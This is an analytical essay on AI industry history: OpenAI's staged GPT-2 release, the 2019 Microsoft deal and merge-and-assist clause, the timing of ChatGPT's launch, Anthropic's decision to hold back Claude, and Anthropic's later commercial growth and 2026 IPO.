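Many academics immediately disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to attract press coverage. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told Clark that OpenAI was doing the "opposite of open". She accused it of spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce its results. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, thought the work was good but that withholding it made it look more important than it was.

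These objections partly conflict. If GPT-2 was nothing special, withholding it did little harm to science, although it also protected nobody. Anandkumar's point about reproducibility is stronger, because researchers cannot check claims about a model they cannot run.

Outsiders set out twice to copy GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to prove that it could be done. The delay had therefore lasted about six months before outsiders with modest resources undid its effect. OpenAI could fairly say that it had predicted this in February and had hoped to encourage restraint like Leahy's. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and the researchers who built GROVER, a fake-news generator,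 also withheld their larger models for a time.

The GROVER paper nevertheless made the best technical case against secrecy. It reported that the largest GROVER model could detect text written by itself and smaller versions with 92 percent accuracy, and argued that defenders therefore needed access to powerful generators. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. It built better detectors from RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text, than from a GPT-2 of similar size. Defenders could manage without the generator but still needed examples of its output, and OpenAI had released a large set of those in May.

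The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model because fake text was easier to make than ever and people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend releasing models in stages, but also describes how easily this can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered an image generator through a website before publishing the model, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

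### The people who wanted bigger models

Anthropic's founders did much of the work that led to these releases. In 2017 Dario Amodei circulated a 26-page essay called "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. 龙 credits the essay with turning OpenAI towards large language models. That probably gives Amodei too much credit, because Alec Radford's research had started the GPT project. But the essay shows that Amodei believed in bigger models well before most people had heard of them.

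According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei and Radford came to work together because Amodei wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with people. One of his safety teams was developing a way to train AI systems on human feedback. Radford's first GPT was too limited for such conversations, so Amodei's researchers trained larger and larger versions while Radford gathered more text, until they reached GPT-2.

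Despite GPT-2's dangers, Amodei wanted to keep moving quickly. According to Hao, he told the company that it should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and Altman agreed. The aim was to get further ahead of other laboratories. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000 advanced chips, at a time when a model trained on a few dozen counted as large. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 at once. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever backed him.

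Amodei could hold both views because he thought it mattered who built the technology. A person who reasons this way will guard a dangerous technology closely but also hurry to build it. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, Roose traces Amodei's thinking to Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could happen. Szilard tried to keep the idea secret, and when that failed, he urged the American government to build the bomb before the Nazis did.

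The February announcement hinted at the same attitude. OpenAI wrote that nobody could control research on such systems without slowing AI as a whole, and did not propose a slowdown. It wanted laboratories to think harder about what they published.

Hao thinks the hurry had serious consequences. She reports that GPT-3's launch led DeepMind to put more resources into language models and prompted Google's researchers to look for ways to catch up. She also argues that no other company was willing to spend without limit on scaling until ChatGPT showed that it was worthwhile. She may be right about the spending, but other companies were already building models larger than GPT-2. By August 2019, the chip company Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many. Without the people who later left, GPT-3 would probably have come later or been smaller, but someone would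 very likely have built something like it.

### GPT-3 and its approved testers

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a May 2020 paper whose first two authors, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, later left to help found Anthropic. Competitors could learn from the paper what they would gain by building larger models, but OpenAI did not publish the model itself.

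In June, OpenAI began offering access through an application programming interface, or API. Customers send text to a model on the company's computers and receive its answer. This lets the company charge for use, watch for misuse and cut off any customer, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model. OpenAI at first admitted only approved testers and later charged for access. It also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft.

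Access to the model became another source of distrust. According to 龙's summary of Roose's Atlantic article, Amodei asked Altman for a list of approved customers, and Altman gave him one. Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Even if he did, that does not prove deceit, because OpenAI could have approved more people after Altman replied or kept separate lists for different purposes. The dispute does suggest that Amodei, the vice president of research, did not control access to a model his own group had built.

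Clark had more success in a dispute over the rapper Kanye West. According to 龙, Altman met West in 2020 and proposed letting him join the test. According to another Chinese-language summary of the article, Altman had promised him early access. In both versions Clark stopped it, and in the second, West's increasingly erratic behaviour was part of the reason. If the story is accurate, a policy director with no formal veto could still overrule the chief executive about a particular customer. But OpenAI lost almost nothing by refusing one celebrity, so this is weak evidence that Clark could have stopped a profitable launch.

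### What the two releases predict

Both releases suggest that the leavers would build a powerful model quickly and then restrict access to it for a while. With GPT-2, the restriction lasted nine months and covered only the larger versions, but they might have delayed a chatbot for a shorter or longer time. OpenAI did not announce the nine months in advance. Before releasing each larger version, it considered the evidence of misuse and what other groups could already build, and both could easily have been different for a chatbot.

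The delay also cost OpenAI no sales, because it had no customers waiting for GPT-2 and eventually gave the model away. There was no market yet for a competitor to take. OpenAI put up with some angry tweets, but if Riedl was right, the controversy was good publicity. A company with a finished chatbot, large computing bills and a competitor close behind would have lost far more by waiting nine months.

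GPT-3 is a closer comparison because money was involved, and Anthropic's future founders seem to have been less willing or less able to delay its release. 龙 reports that Amodei resented the decision to make OpenAI a commercial company, but the API opened in June 2020, while he was still vice president of research and Clark was in charge of policy. Perhaps they accepted the API because it let OpenAI keep control of the model, or perhaps they objected and lost. The disputes that have become public were about who could use GPT-3 and whether Altman was telling the truth about it, rather than whether OpenAI should sell it.

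This matters most for the scenario in which they stay without new powers. They had helped delay GPT-2 when senior colleagues were willing to accept this, and Clark could apparently keep out an individual unsuitable tester. To hold back a product that Altman wanted to launch, they would probably have needed the safety veto they reportedly requested a few months later.

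## What did they win and lose in the 2019 Microsoft deal?

A year before he reportedly asked for a veto over releases, Dario Amodei tried to get a term protecting the merge-and-assist clause into OpenAI's first investment deal with Microsoft. He failed, but the deal brought OpenAI the money and computers that his plans for larger models required.

### What the companies agreed

OpenAI (2019) announced the deal on 22 July in a post by Greg Brockman. Microsoft would invest $1 billion, and the two companies would develop supercomputers within Azure, Microsoft's service for renting computing power over the internet. Azure would become OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its existing services there. Kahn (2019) pointed out in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands...* that some of the billion might therefore return to Microsoft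 as payment for computing.

OpenAI had good reason to want the money, because its competitors often belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for servers. OpenAI had reportedly spent millions on computing just to teach a system to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover such costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Eleven months later it nonetheless launched a product, the GPT-3 API.

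Microsoft's commercial rights covered only "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft omitted that qualifier from its press release, where it wrote only of "new AI technologies". The announcements did not explain who would decide when a system counted as AGI. In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 regardless of "OpenAI's technology progress", which the programmer Simon Willison reads as the end of the contract's AGI provision.

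The companies did not disclose the exact terms of the 2019 deal, but Brockman gave Kahn a few more details. Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in the capped-profit company. It also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. OpenAI would not reveal the cap on Microsoft's profits, which was separate from the one for first-round investors.

Brockman saw no contradiction between the deal and OpenAI's founding ideals. "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," he told Kahn, and it would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission. If that account was complete, people worried about safety had lost very little, since OpenAI could still keep a dangerous model to itself.

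Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that after the deal, some of Amodei's colleagues discovered Altman had promised Microsoft access to more of OpenAI's technology than they had understood from him. They feared these promises would make it hard to stop the deployment of a model that turned out to be unsafe. Brockman and the worried staff could both have been right about the contract, since OpenAI may have had the legal right to refuse Microsoft a licence and still have found it very difficult to refuse a shareholder that ran all its computers.

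### What the merge-and-assist clause was for

The clause is in the long-term safety section of OpenAI's charter. The charter expresses concern that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and therefore promises to help a safety-conscious competitor. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

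To see how this might help, imagine two laboratories that are each about a year from AGI. Both would like to spend six months on safety tests, but each expects the other to overtake it if it pauses, so neither runs them. Now suppose the laboratory slightly behind has promised to stop competing and help the leader. The leader can then run the tests without expecting to be overtaken, provided that it believes the promise.

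According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, Amodei's notes show that he had argued for including this provision in the charter. In 2019 he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal, and preserving the clause was at the top.

The clause had weaknesses unrelated to Microsoft. OpenAI would itself judge whether a competitor shared its values and how close that competitor was to AGI, so leaders who wanted to keep competing could always decide that the competitor didn't qualify. The charter also never mentions a merger, despite the clause's usual name, so OpenAI could in principle have helped another laboratory by lending it researchers or sharing results.

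### How a merger veto would empty it

According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, Amodei thought OpenAI would most likely keep its promise by letting the other project acquire it, so he insisted that Microsoft have no power to block an acquisition.

Suppose that Google's DeepMind had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and that OpenAI's board considered it careful and well-intentioned. The charter's promise would then apply. The board might agree to a merger because it thought OpenAI's researchers, code and models would do the most good inside DeepMind. But Microsoft competes with Google and would have paid for much of the work, so it would almost certainly refuse. OpenAI could still stop training its own models and offer advice, but it could not merge without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft would therefore partly decide how far OpenAI honoured the charter, though it had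 never signed up to it.

The exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights would not help, because the clause is supposed to take effect before anyone has AGI, when everything OpenAI owns is still "pre-AGI".

A veto also let Microsoft avoid OpenAI's rule that directors with a financial stake could not vote on conflicts between investors and the mission. A proposal to join Microsoft's competitor would clearly be such a conflict, but Microsoft would not need a vote if it had a contractual right to block mergers.

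Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to ask for this provision. An investor that puts a billion dollars into a company does not want it to pass to a competitor, and investors with minority stakes often negotiate a say over mergers. Altman may have had to accept the clause or go without the money.

OpenAI's board did once propose a merger with a safety-conscious competitor. Palazzolo reports in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors approached Amodei in 2023 about combining OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of trying to persuade him to replace Altman. The idea did not get far. There is no sign that Microsoft's 2019 right was the reason, or that it still applied by then. The board was looking for a chief executive rather than invoking the charter. But if the right had still applied, Microsoft could have stopped the merger even if both boards supported it.

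### What Altman told Amodei

The reporters agree that Amodei made the demand and that it failed. They give different accounts of what Altman told him about it.

| Account | Altman's answer to the demand | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Farrow and Marantz, quoted by thezvi | He agreed to it | Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block mergers, and Altman denied that it existed |
| Roose, summarised by 龙 | He said Microsoft would not accept it | Amodei concluded that Altman had given way to close the deal, or had never asked, and had lied to him |
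| Roose, summarised by 量子位 | He agreed to deal with it | The term never reached the contract, and Amodei said Altman had let him think he had discussed it with Microsoft |

Farrow and Marantz give the most detailed account. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered the provision and confronted Altman. Altman denied it was there, so Amodei read it aloud to him and then made another colleague confirm it to Altman. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman says he does not remember this, and told Roose much the same.

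The three accounts could describe one sequence of events. Altman might have agreed to the demand, failed to get it past Microsoft, avoided telling Amodei, and blamed Microsoft once Amodei found out. But if he had told Amodei before June that Microsoft refused, Amodei would have had much less reason to be shocked by what he found. In that case Altman was at least open about the result, and the accusation of lying depends on Amodei's guess about what happened in the talks with Microsoft, whereas in the New Yorker's version Altman denied something that was written on the page in front of him.

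The accounts also differ over what the contract contained. Roose's summarisers say it lacked a promise by Microsoft not to obstruct a merger, while Farrow and Marantz say somebody had added a power to veto one. If the promise was only missing, Microsoft would have had whatever rights its shares and the rest of the contract gave it. An explicit veto would have weakened the clause much more.

The New Yorker's version deserves more weight on that point. In it, Amodei reads from the text in front of a colleague who could contradict him, and thezvi quotes the passage word for word. The Chinese articles paraphrase Roose, and one of them, from 量子位, wrongly places the quarrel over GPT-3's testers before the Microsoft investment, when testing began almost a year after the investment. Altman's reply that he doesn't remember is also weak against a story this specific, though it is not an admission.

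The provision therefore probably existed, but whether Altman knowingly lied about it is less certain. A chief executive closing the largest deal of his career might lose track of a paragraph that lawyers had inserted late, and deny it in good faith until somebody showed him. Amodei's conclusion that Altman had deceived him is plausible, but Amodei was already keeping notes on occasions when he thought Altman had misled him.

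His figure of 80 percent is an exaggeration, at least as a description of the text. The clause is one promise in a charter that also covers the distribution of benefits, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. He presumably meant that this promise required OpenAI to give something up. OpenAI could keep most of the others and still win the race.

### How much power he had

By 2019 Amodei and Sutskever were the two most influential research leaders at OpenAI. Amodei had enough influence to make a demand and, in two of the three accounts, to get Altman's agreement. But he was not part of the negotiations and had no reliable way to find out what Altman had conceded. He learned of the provision when the contract was nearly finished, and by then he could only object to it.

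Amodei had at least three weeks between the June discovery and the announcement of the deal. By Farrow and Marantz's account, OpenAI's staff had already killed the countries plan by talking about quitting. Amodei could have tried the same thing, and he had a brother-in-law on the board to complain to. But the countries plan was speculative, while Microsoft was offering a billion dollars and was about to supply the chips he wanted for GPT-3. If he had stopped the deal, he would also have wrecked his own research programme.

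The main reason to doubt that he regarded the clause as essential is that he stayed for another eighteen months, accepted a promotion that autumn, and led the work on GPT-3. The announcements do not tie the billion dollars to any particular model, but it is hard to see how OpenAI would have trained GPT-3 in 2020 without Microsoft's computers. On this view, he made the same trade as Altman and later resented what they had given up.

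That is partly fair. He evidently preferred an OpenAI with Microsoft's money and a damaged charter to one that had solved neither problem. But people often stay in a job after a betrayal, especially when leaving means starting again with nothing, and he did consider moving to DeepMind that year. By the time he left, he also had the grievances over power and credit that Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI* describes. The Microsoft deal probably mattered more as a lesson about Altman's assurances than as a reason to resign immediately.

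It is also doubtful that a victory in 2019 would have lasted. OpenAI kept presenting the clause as a safeguard, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. If Microsoft still had its veto then, that description overstated the protection the clause offered. In June 2025 Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz call this arguably the moment for OpenAI to consider working with its competitors, but the company kept competing. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, according to Euronews (2026), though the old charter was still on OpenAI's website that June.

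By then Altman had begun to warn of a different danger. Euronews quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was "for no one to have the ring." This is a serious objection to the clause, because a merger of the two leading laboratories might end a dangerous race but would also give one organisation control of the technology. Amodei's side would have to trust whoever ran the merged laboratory, and he had left OpenAI largely because he did not trust the person in charge.

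The contract was seventeen months old when Anthropic's founders resigned, so staying could not have undone it. In every scenario they would have worked under its terms unless OpenAI renegotiated them, as it later did when it needed more of Microsoft's money. If they had stayed without new powers, they would have depended on Altman's word in the next negotiation as much as they had in the first. The veto over releases that they reportedly wanted would not have covered a contract with an investor. The direct line to the board would have helped more, since Amodei could have asked the directors to read the merger provision before anyone signed it.

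## Would ChatGPT have been launched later?

ChatGPT would probably have been launched later, but by months rather than years. OpenAI launched it on 30 November 2022, almost two years after Anthropic's founders resigned. The best reason to expect a later launch is that OpenAI would not have faced competition from Anthropic, rather than that the founders were cautious. According to four unnamed people in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), Altman rushed the launch because he had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

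### Two weeks in November

ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI added some training for conversation and a free web page where anyone could type a question. Developers had already been using similar models through OpenAI's paid API for months, which helps explain why few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT.

OpenAI's big project that year was GPT-4. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that the model was nearly ready by mid-November and that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023. Then an executive told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". The order confused some employees, who had spent the year preparing a much better model.

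Some of the staff who knew about the launch placed bets on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Business Insider reports that Brockman had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4. He had some reason to expect less from ChatGPT. In Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity*, he recalls that early testers didn't know what to ask it, and that OpenAI had tried and failed to build expert chatbots for particular fields. Meta had also just withdrawn a bot called Galactica because it produced false information.

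The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Altman apparently did not tell the board, which had the power to dismiss him, before the launch. The former director Helen Toner said in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). When PYMNTS asked OpenAI about her accusations, the company referred it to an earlier statement. The directors came to hold the episode against Altman.

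None of these accounts describes a tense meeting about whether to release a powerful technology, where the leavers might have argued against ChatGPT. To delay the launch, they would first have had to see that a chat page for a model already on sale was worth opposing.

### Was Anthropic the reason for the hurry?

The Reuters article, which The Indian Express carried in full, describes two related projects at OpenAI in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", while co-founder John Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. OpenAI considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November, and Altman told staff to release one as quickly as possible. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman did not respond, so the article contains no reply from OpenAI to this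 part of the story.

Forbes published a different explanation in February 2023, which Willison (2025) quotes. In that version, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had prompted a surge of activity in AI.

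The two explanations are compatible. The failure of the specialist tools would explain why OpenAI went back to a general chatbot, but not why the staff had only two weeks to finish it. A rumour about a competitor would explain the deadline. Executives talking to a business magazine in early 2023 also had little reason to volunteer that their former colleagues had frightened them into the launch. But Reuters' sources are anonymous, and its article appeared more than three years after the launch, when almost everyone was explaining the two companies' history as a rivalry.

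If Reuters is right, then without Anthropic OpenAI would probably have kept to something like the March 2023 plan, and the public would have waited about three and a half months longer. If the Forbes account is complete, ChatGPT would have come out at about the same time. The lack of a rival would therefore have delayed the launch by between zero and four months.

A rumour about some other company might have had the same effect, but other companies had already released chatbots to the public that autumn, and none of them seems to have prompted a two-week deadline. Altman may have taken this competitor more seriously because he knew its founders had built GPT-3.

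### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. By the time it published this, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

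The most detailed account is *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME. Perrigo writes that Claude finished training in the summer, when Anthropic had about 50 people. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make the company rich and famous, but he was afraid of setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." He compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both do.

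He gave the same reason in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic had waited and could release its own chatbot once somebody else had released one, but "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. He thought the decision had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

All of this comes from Anthropic. The company first explained the decision in March 2023, the same month it launched Claude, when it needed a good reason for being second. A start-up of 50 people would also have struggled to serve millions of users, and might have held back for that reason, whatever it thought about arms races. There is better evidence that Claude existed before ChatGPT came out than there is for the motive, since Reuters' sources describe rumours of it at OpenAI by then. The stated motive is still believable. It matches Amodei's advice at OpenAI in 2019 to build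 fast and release later, and it would be odd to invent a story for investors in which the company gave up a fortune.

Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back may not have slowed anyone down. In the comments on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, the 2023 statement as posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought it unclear that the decision had done much to prevent racing. Another pointed out that if OpenAI had behaved as Anthropic did, the huge wave of hype would not have come for a while. Both comments are reasonable, but they were written before Reuters reported the rumour. If that report is accurate, Anthropic delayed the boom by a few months by keeping Claude private, then brought it forward by a few months when word of Claude got out. The net effect on the date could easily have been zero.

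In 2022, Amodei had a finished chatbot and full authority over its release, and he chose to wait. This is the best available evidence of what he would have done with a veto at OpenAI.

### Working out the delay

The leavers and their former colleagues made three comparable decisions, and each gives a rough length for a cautious release.

With GPT-2, OpenAI waited 264 days, or almost nine months, between the announcement and the full release.

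Gwern's *Is OpenAI OK?* puts the end of GPT-4's training at about August 2022. OpenAI released the model about seven months later, in March 2023, without any involvement from Anthropic's founders. Caution may not explain all of that delay. According to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023), ChatGPT became so popular that OpenAI moved some of its traffic onto the supercomputer it used for training, and work on GPT-4 became a lower priority.

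Claude's interval is the least exact. It began in the spring or summer of 2022, depending on whether one follows Anthropic or Perrigo, and ended with the public launch in March 2023, so it lasted seven to twelve months. It would have been longer if ChatGPT had not launched first, since Amodei says Anthropic felt free to release Claude only once ChatGPT had started the race.

The launch date these lengths imply for ChatGPT depends on when the wait starts. In the table, "early 2022" means February.

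| Earlier wait | Length | If it starts when GPT-3.5 was trained | If it starts when GPT-4 was trained | If it starts on 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | September 2022 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| GPT-2 | Almost 9 months | November 2022 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
| Claude | 7 to 12 months | September 2022 to February 2023 | March to August 2023 | June to November 2023 |

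Any estimate of a delay depends more on the date it is counted from than on which earlier release is used as the precedent. Counted from the end of GPT-3.5's training, the wait for ChatGPT was already about as long as the wait for GPT-2, so Anthropic's founders could plausibly have had no objection. OpenAI had been selling similar models through the API, and people who had accepted the sale of GPT-3 would have found it awkward to call a chat page reckless.

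The last column is too pessimistic. It assumes that OpenAI would have begun to think about safety only when the product was ready to launch, although its staff and customers had been using the model all year.

The middle column is the most useful, because without the rumour OpenAI might well have launched its assistant with GPT-4. It puts the launch between March and August 2023, a delay of three and a half to nine months, with May as a sensible guess. This assumes that Anthropic's founders could have imposed a wait if they had stayed. The range is not a confidence interval, since it rests on three cases that differ in almost every way.

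### How long competitors would have allowed

A long delay at OpenAI would have achieved little if somebody else had launched the chatbot that started the boom. By November 2022, four other organisations had something to launch:

- Google had shown its LaMDA chatbot in 2021, and in August 2022 it began to let small numbers of people try it through an app.
- Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public that same month.
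- DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow in a September paper but did not release it.
- Character.AI, a start-up founded by two of the engineers behind LaMDA, opened its site in September and let people talk to invented characters.

Two chatbots, BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI, were open to the public before ChatGPT, and neither set off a race. People found BlenderBot 3 unimpressive, and Character.AI offered entertainment. To set off a race, a competitor would have had to build a useful general assistant and be willing to release it.

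Google had the model but was unwilling to risk releasing it. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company would not yet let people use such systems to produce material in bulk without controls. He said he didn't think it would be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that" (Fortune, 2023).

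The dates of competitors' chatbots don't show how soon they would have launched without ChatGPT. Google opened its Bard chatbot in March 2023, and Roose mentions that the Chinese company Baidu was planning one for the same month, but both were reacting to ChatGPT. Hao's argument that no other company would spend without limit on scaling until ChatGPT had shown the way also suggests that the competitors would have been slow.

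Still, they probably wouldn't all have held back through 2023. Character.AI had no large business to protect, and its founders had left Google to release chatbots to the public. OpenAI's own customers were another source of pressure, since any of them could have built a chat page on GPT-3.5 unless OpenAI forbade it. It seems more likely than not that someone would have released a useful public chatbot by the end of 2023.

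Once that happened, OpenAI's delay would have ended almost immediately. Altman needed only two weeks after hearing a rumour, and Amodei's stated reason for waiting would no longer have applied once the race had begun. Competition therefore rules out a delay of much more than a year but hardly affects an estimate of four to nine months.

### Would OpenAI have had better models sooner?

Anthropic's founders might have delayed ChatGPT's launch, but they had also helped build GPT-3, and OpenAI might have reached GPT-4 earlier if they had stayed.

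Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, argues that OpenAI's advantage in 2020 was taste. It had less money than DeepMind or Google, but a few of its people, including Amodei, Kaplan, Radford and Sutskever, bet on scaling just as it began to work. Most of them have since left. He adds that safety research has often made models more capable, as when training on human feedback turned language models into useful chatbots, so a company that drives out its safety researchers is "eating their seed-corn".

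Anthropic's progress supports part of this. The group started in early 2021 with no computers, and by the summer of 2022 it had a chatbot that, according to Perrigo, was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. With OpenAI's computers, the group could presumably have built it sooner.

But OpenAI kept making progress without them. It finished training GPT-4 about twenty months after the split, and Gwern wonders whether the magic wore off only after that. His essay responds to Sutskever's departure in 2024 and covers several waves of resignations, so we can't use it to judge how much the first wave hurt OpenAI. OpenAI's remaining researchers also went on to lead in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reuters reports that Amodei moved researchers onto these around late 2024, after he saw OpenAI's early success. Large models also need large computers,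 and even the best researchers could not have made Microsoft deliver those faster.

The people who left could plausibly have helped OpenAI finish training GPT-4 a few months sooner. If training had ended three months earlier, in May 2022, the same wait of seven to twelve months would have put the release between December 2022 and May 2023. The public would then have got its first good chatbot at about the time it actually did, or up to half a year later, but the model would have been GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5.

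Amodei's policy of building fast and releasing slowly should produce roughly that outcome, which is not obviously safer. The public, the press and governments would have gone straight from systems that few people used to one much stronger than the original ChatGPT, without months of practice on a weaker one. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had been worrying about for years. But OpenAI would have had longer to test the model before it faced a race with competitors.

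### The answer for each version of staying

If the leavers had *stayed without new powers*, OpenAI would most likely have launched its assistant in March 2023, with GPT-4. Nearly all of that delay would have come from the absence of the rumour, and very little from anything the leavers did. As the heads of research and safety, they would surely have known about the launch, unlike the safety staff who didn't, and they could have complained. But Altman did not consult his board about ChatGPT, and he would hardly have needed his vice presidents' consent.

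In this version, ChatGPT could even have launched earlier. Anthropic's founders would probably have built their chatbot anyway, and OpenAI would have had a finished product by the summer of 2022. Amodei could hold Claude back at Anthropic because he was in charge, but at OpenAI Altman could have ordered the chatbot's release. However, Altman was not especially keen on chatbots at the time, if Forbes is right that he shelved one that autumn. A reasonable estimate is that ChatGPT would have launched between a few months earlier and four months later than it did.

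*Staying on their terms* gives the longest delay. With a veto over new products, Amodei could have held back ChatGPT as he held back Claude. The estimate of March to August 2023 therefore applies, with competitors limiting the delay to about the end of that year. His direct line to the board would also have mattered, because the directors would not have had to learn about the launch from Twitter. But he might not have used the veto on this product. In November 2022 almost everyone at OpenAI thought ChatGPT was a minor demonstration, and a person with a veto has to save it for things that look important. His decision about Claude suggests that he saw the danger when others did not, but he has described it that way only since ChatGPT proved him right.

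If they had *left later*, ChatGPT's launch date would have depended on when they left. If they had left in the summer of 2021, Anthropic would have been about half a year behind its real schedule. It might have had no chatbot to prompt rumours in November 2022, and ChatGPT would then have waited for GPT-4 in March. If they had left in the summer of 2022, Altman would have known exactly what they could build without needing a rumour, because they would have been building it at OpenAI until they left. ChatGPT might then have appeared in the autumn. If they had still been at OpenAI that November and resigned over the launch, they would have delayed it by a few weeks at most.

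## What does Anthropic's own commercial record show?

Dario Amodei ran Anthropic and no longer needed Altman's approval. Brockman worked for a competitor, and no product went out against Amodei's wishes. The founders' decisions at Anthropic are therefore the best evidence of what they would have wanted from OpenAI. They built one of the most valuable companies in the world and refused some customers and some uses of their models. In February 2026, they withdrew their main promise to stop training models that they couldn't make safe.

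Critics conclude that the founders would have commercialised OpenAI too. Defenders reply that Anthropic kept limits that OpenAI did not. Both rely on how the founders behaved while competing with OpenAI, and that competition would not have existed in the same form if they had stayed.

### From fifty people to the stock market

Amodei's 2021 plan for a laboratory of about 50 people put the cost of building AGI at about $10 billion, according to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting. A staff that small would cost little next to $10 billion, so nearly all the money would have gone on computers. The sum was ten times what Microsoft had put into OpenAI in 2019. Nobody was likely to donate that much, so the plan already needed investors or customers on a scale that OpenAI had not yet reached.

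Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, the same week as GPT-4. Almost nobody noticed, according to Neuron Makers, an online book about AI. Anthropic at first limited access to users it had approved, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. The general public got access with Claude 2 that July, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported.

Anthropic's funding came from companies that rent out computers. Google invested in February 2023 and Amazon that September, and by the end of 2024 Amazon had put in $8 billion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. Both also supplied Anthropic with computing power, so much of the money goes back to the investor as rent, as with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion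 with Amazon over ten years.

OpenAI had promised to use only Microsoft's cloud, whereas Anthropic has large contracts with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Having several suppliers should make it easier for Anthropic to refuse any one of them.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33 billion. Anthropic's run rate, which is its latest revenue scaled up to a full year, was $1.4 billion in March 2025, according to Big Technology. By August 2026 it had reportedly reached $70 billion, a figure that 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) repeats without naming a source. The figure is believable because Anthropic puts its revenue for July to September at $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year.

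Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private share sales to companies such as Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) puts the company's value that day at up to $1.5 trillion, or about $2 trillion including shares promised to employees. Each of the seven founders now has a stake worth over $20 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that they have made a non-binding pledge to give 80 percent of their stakes to charity.

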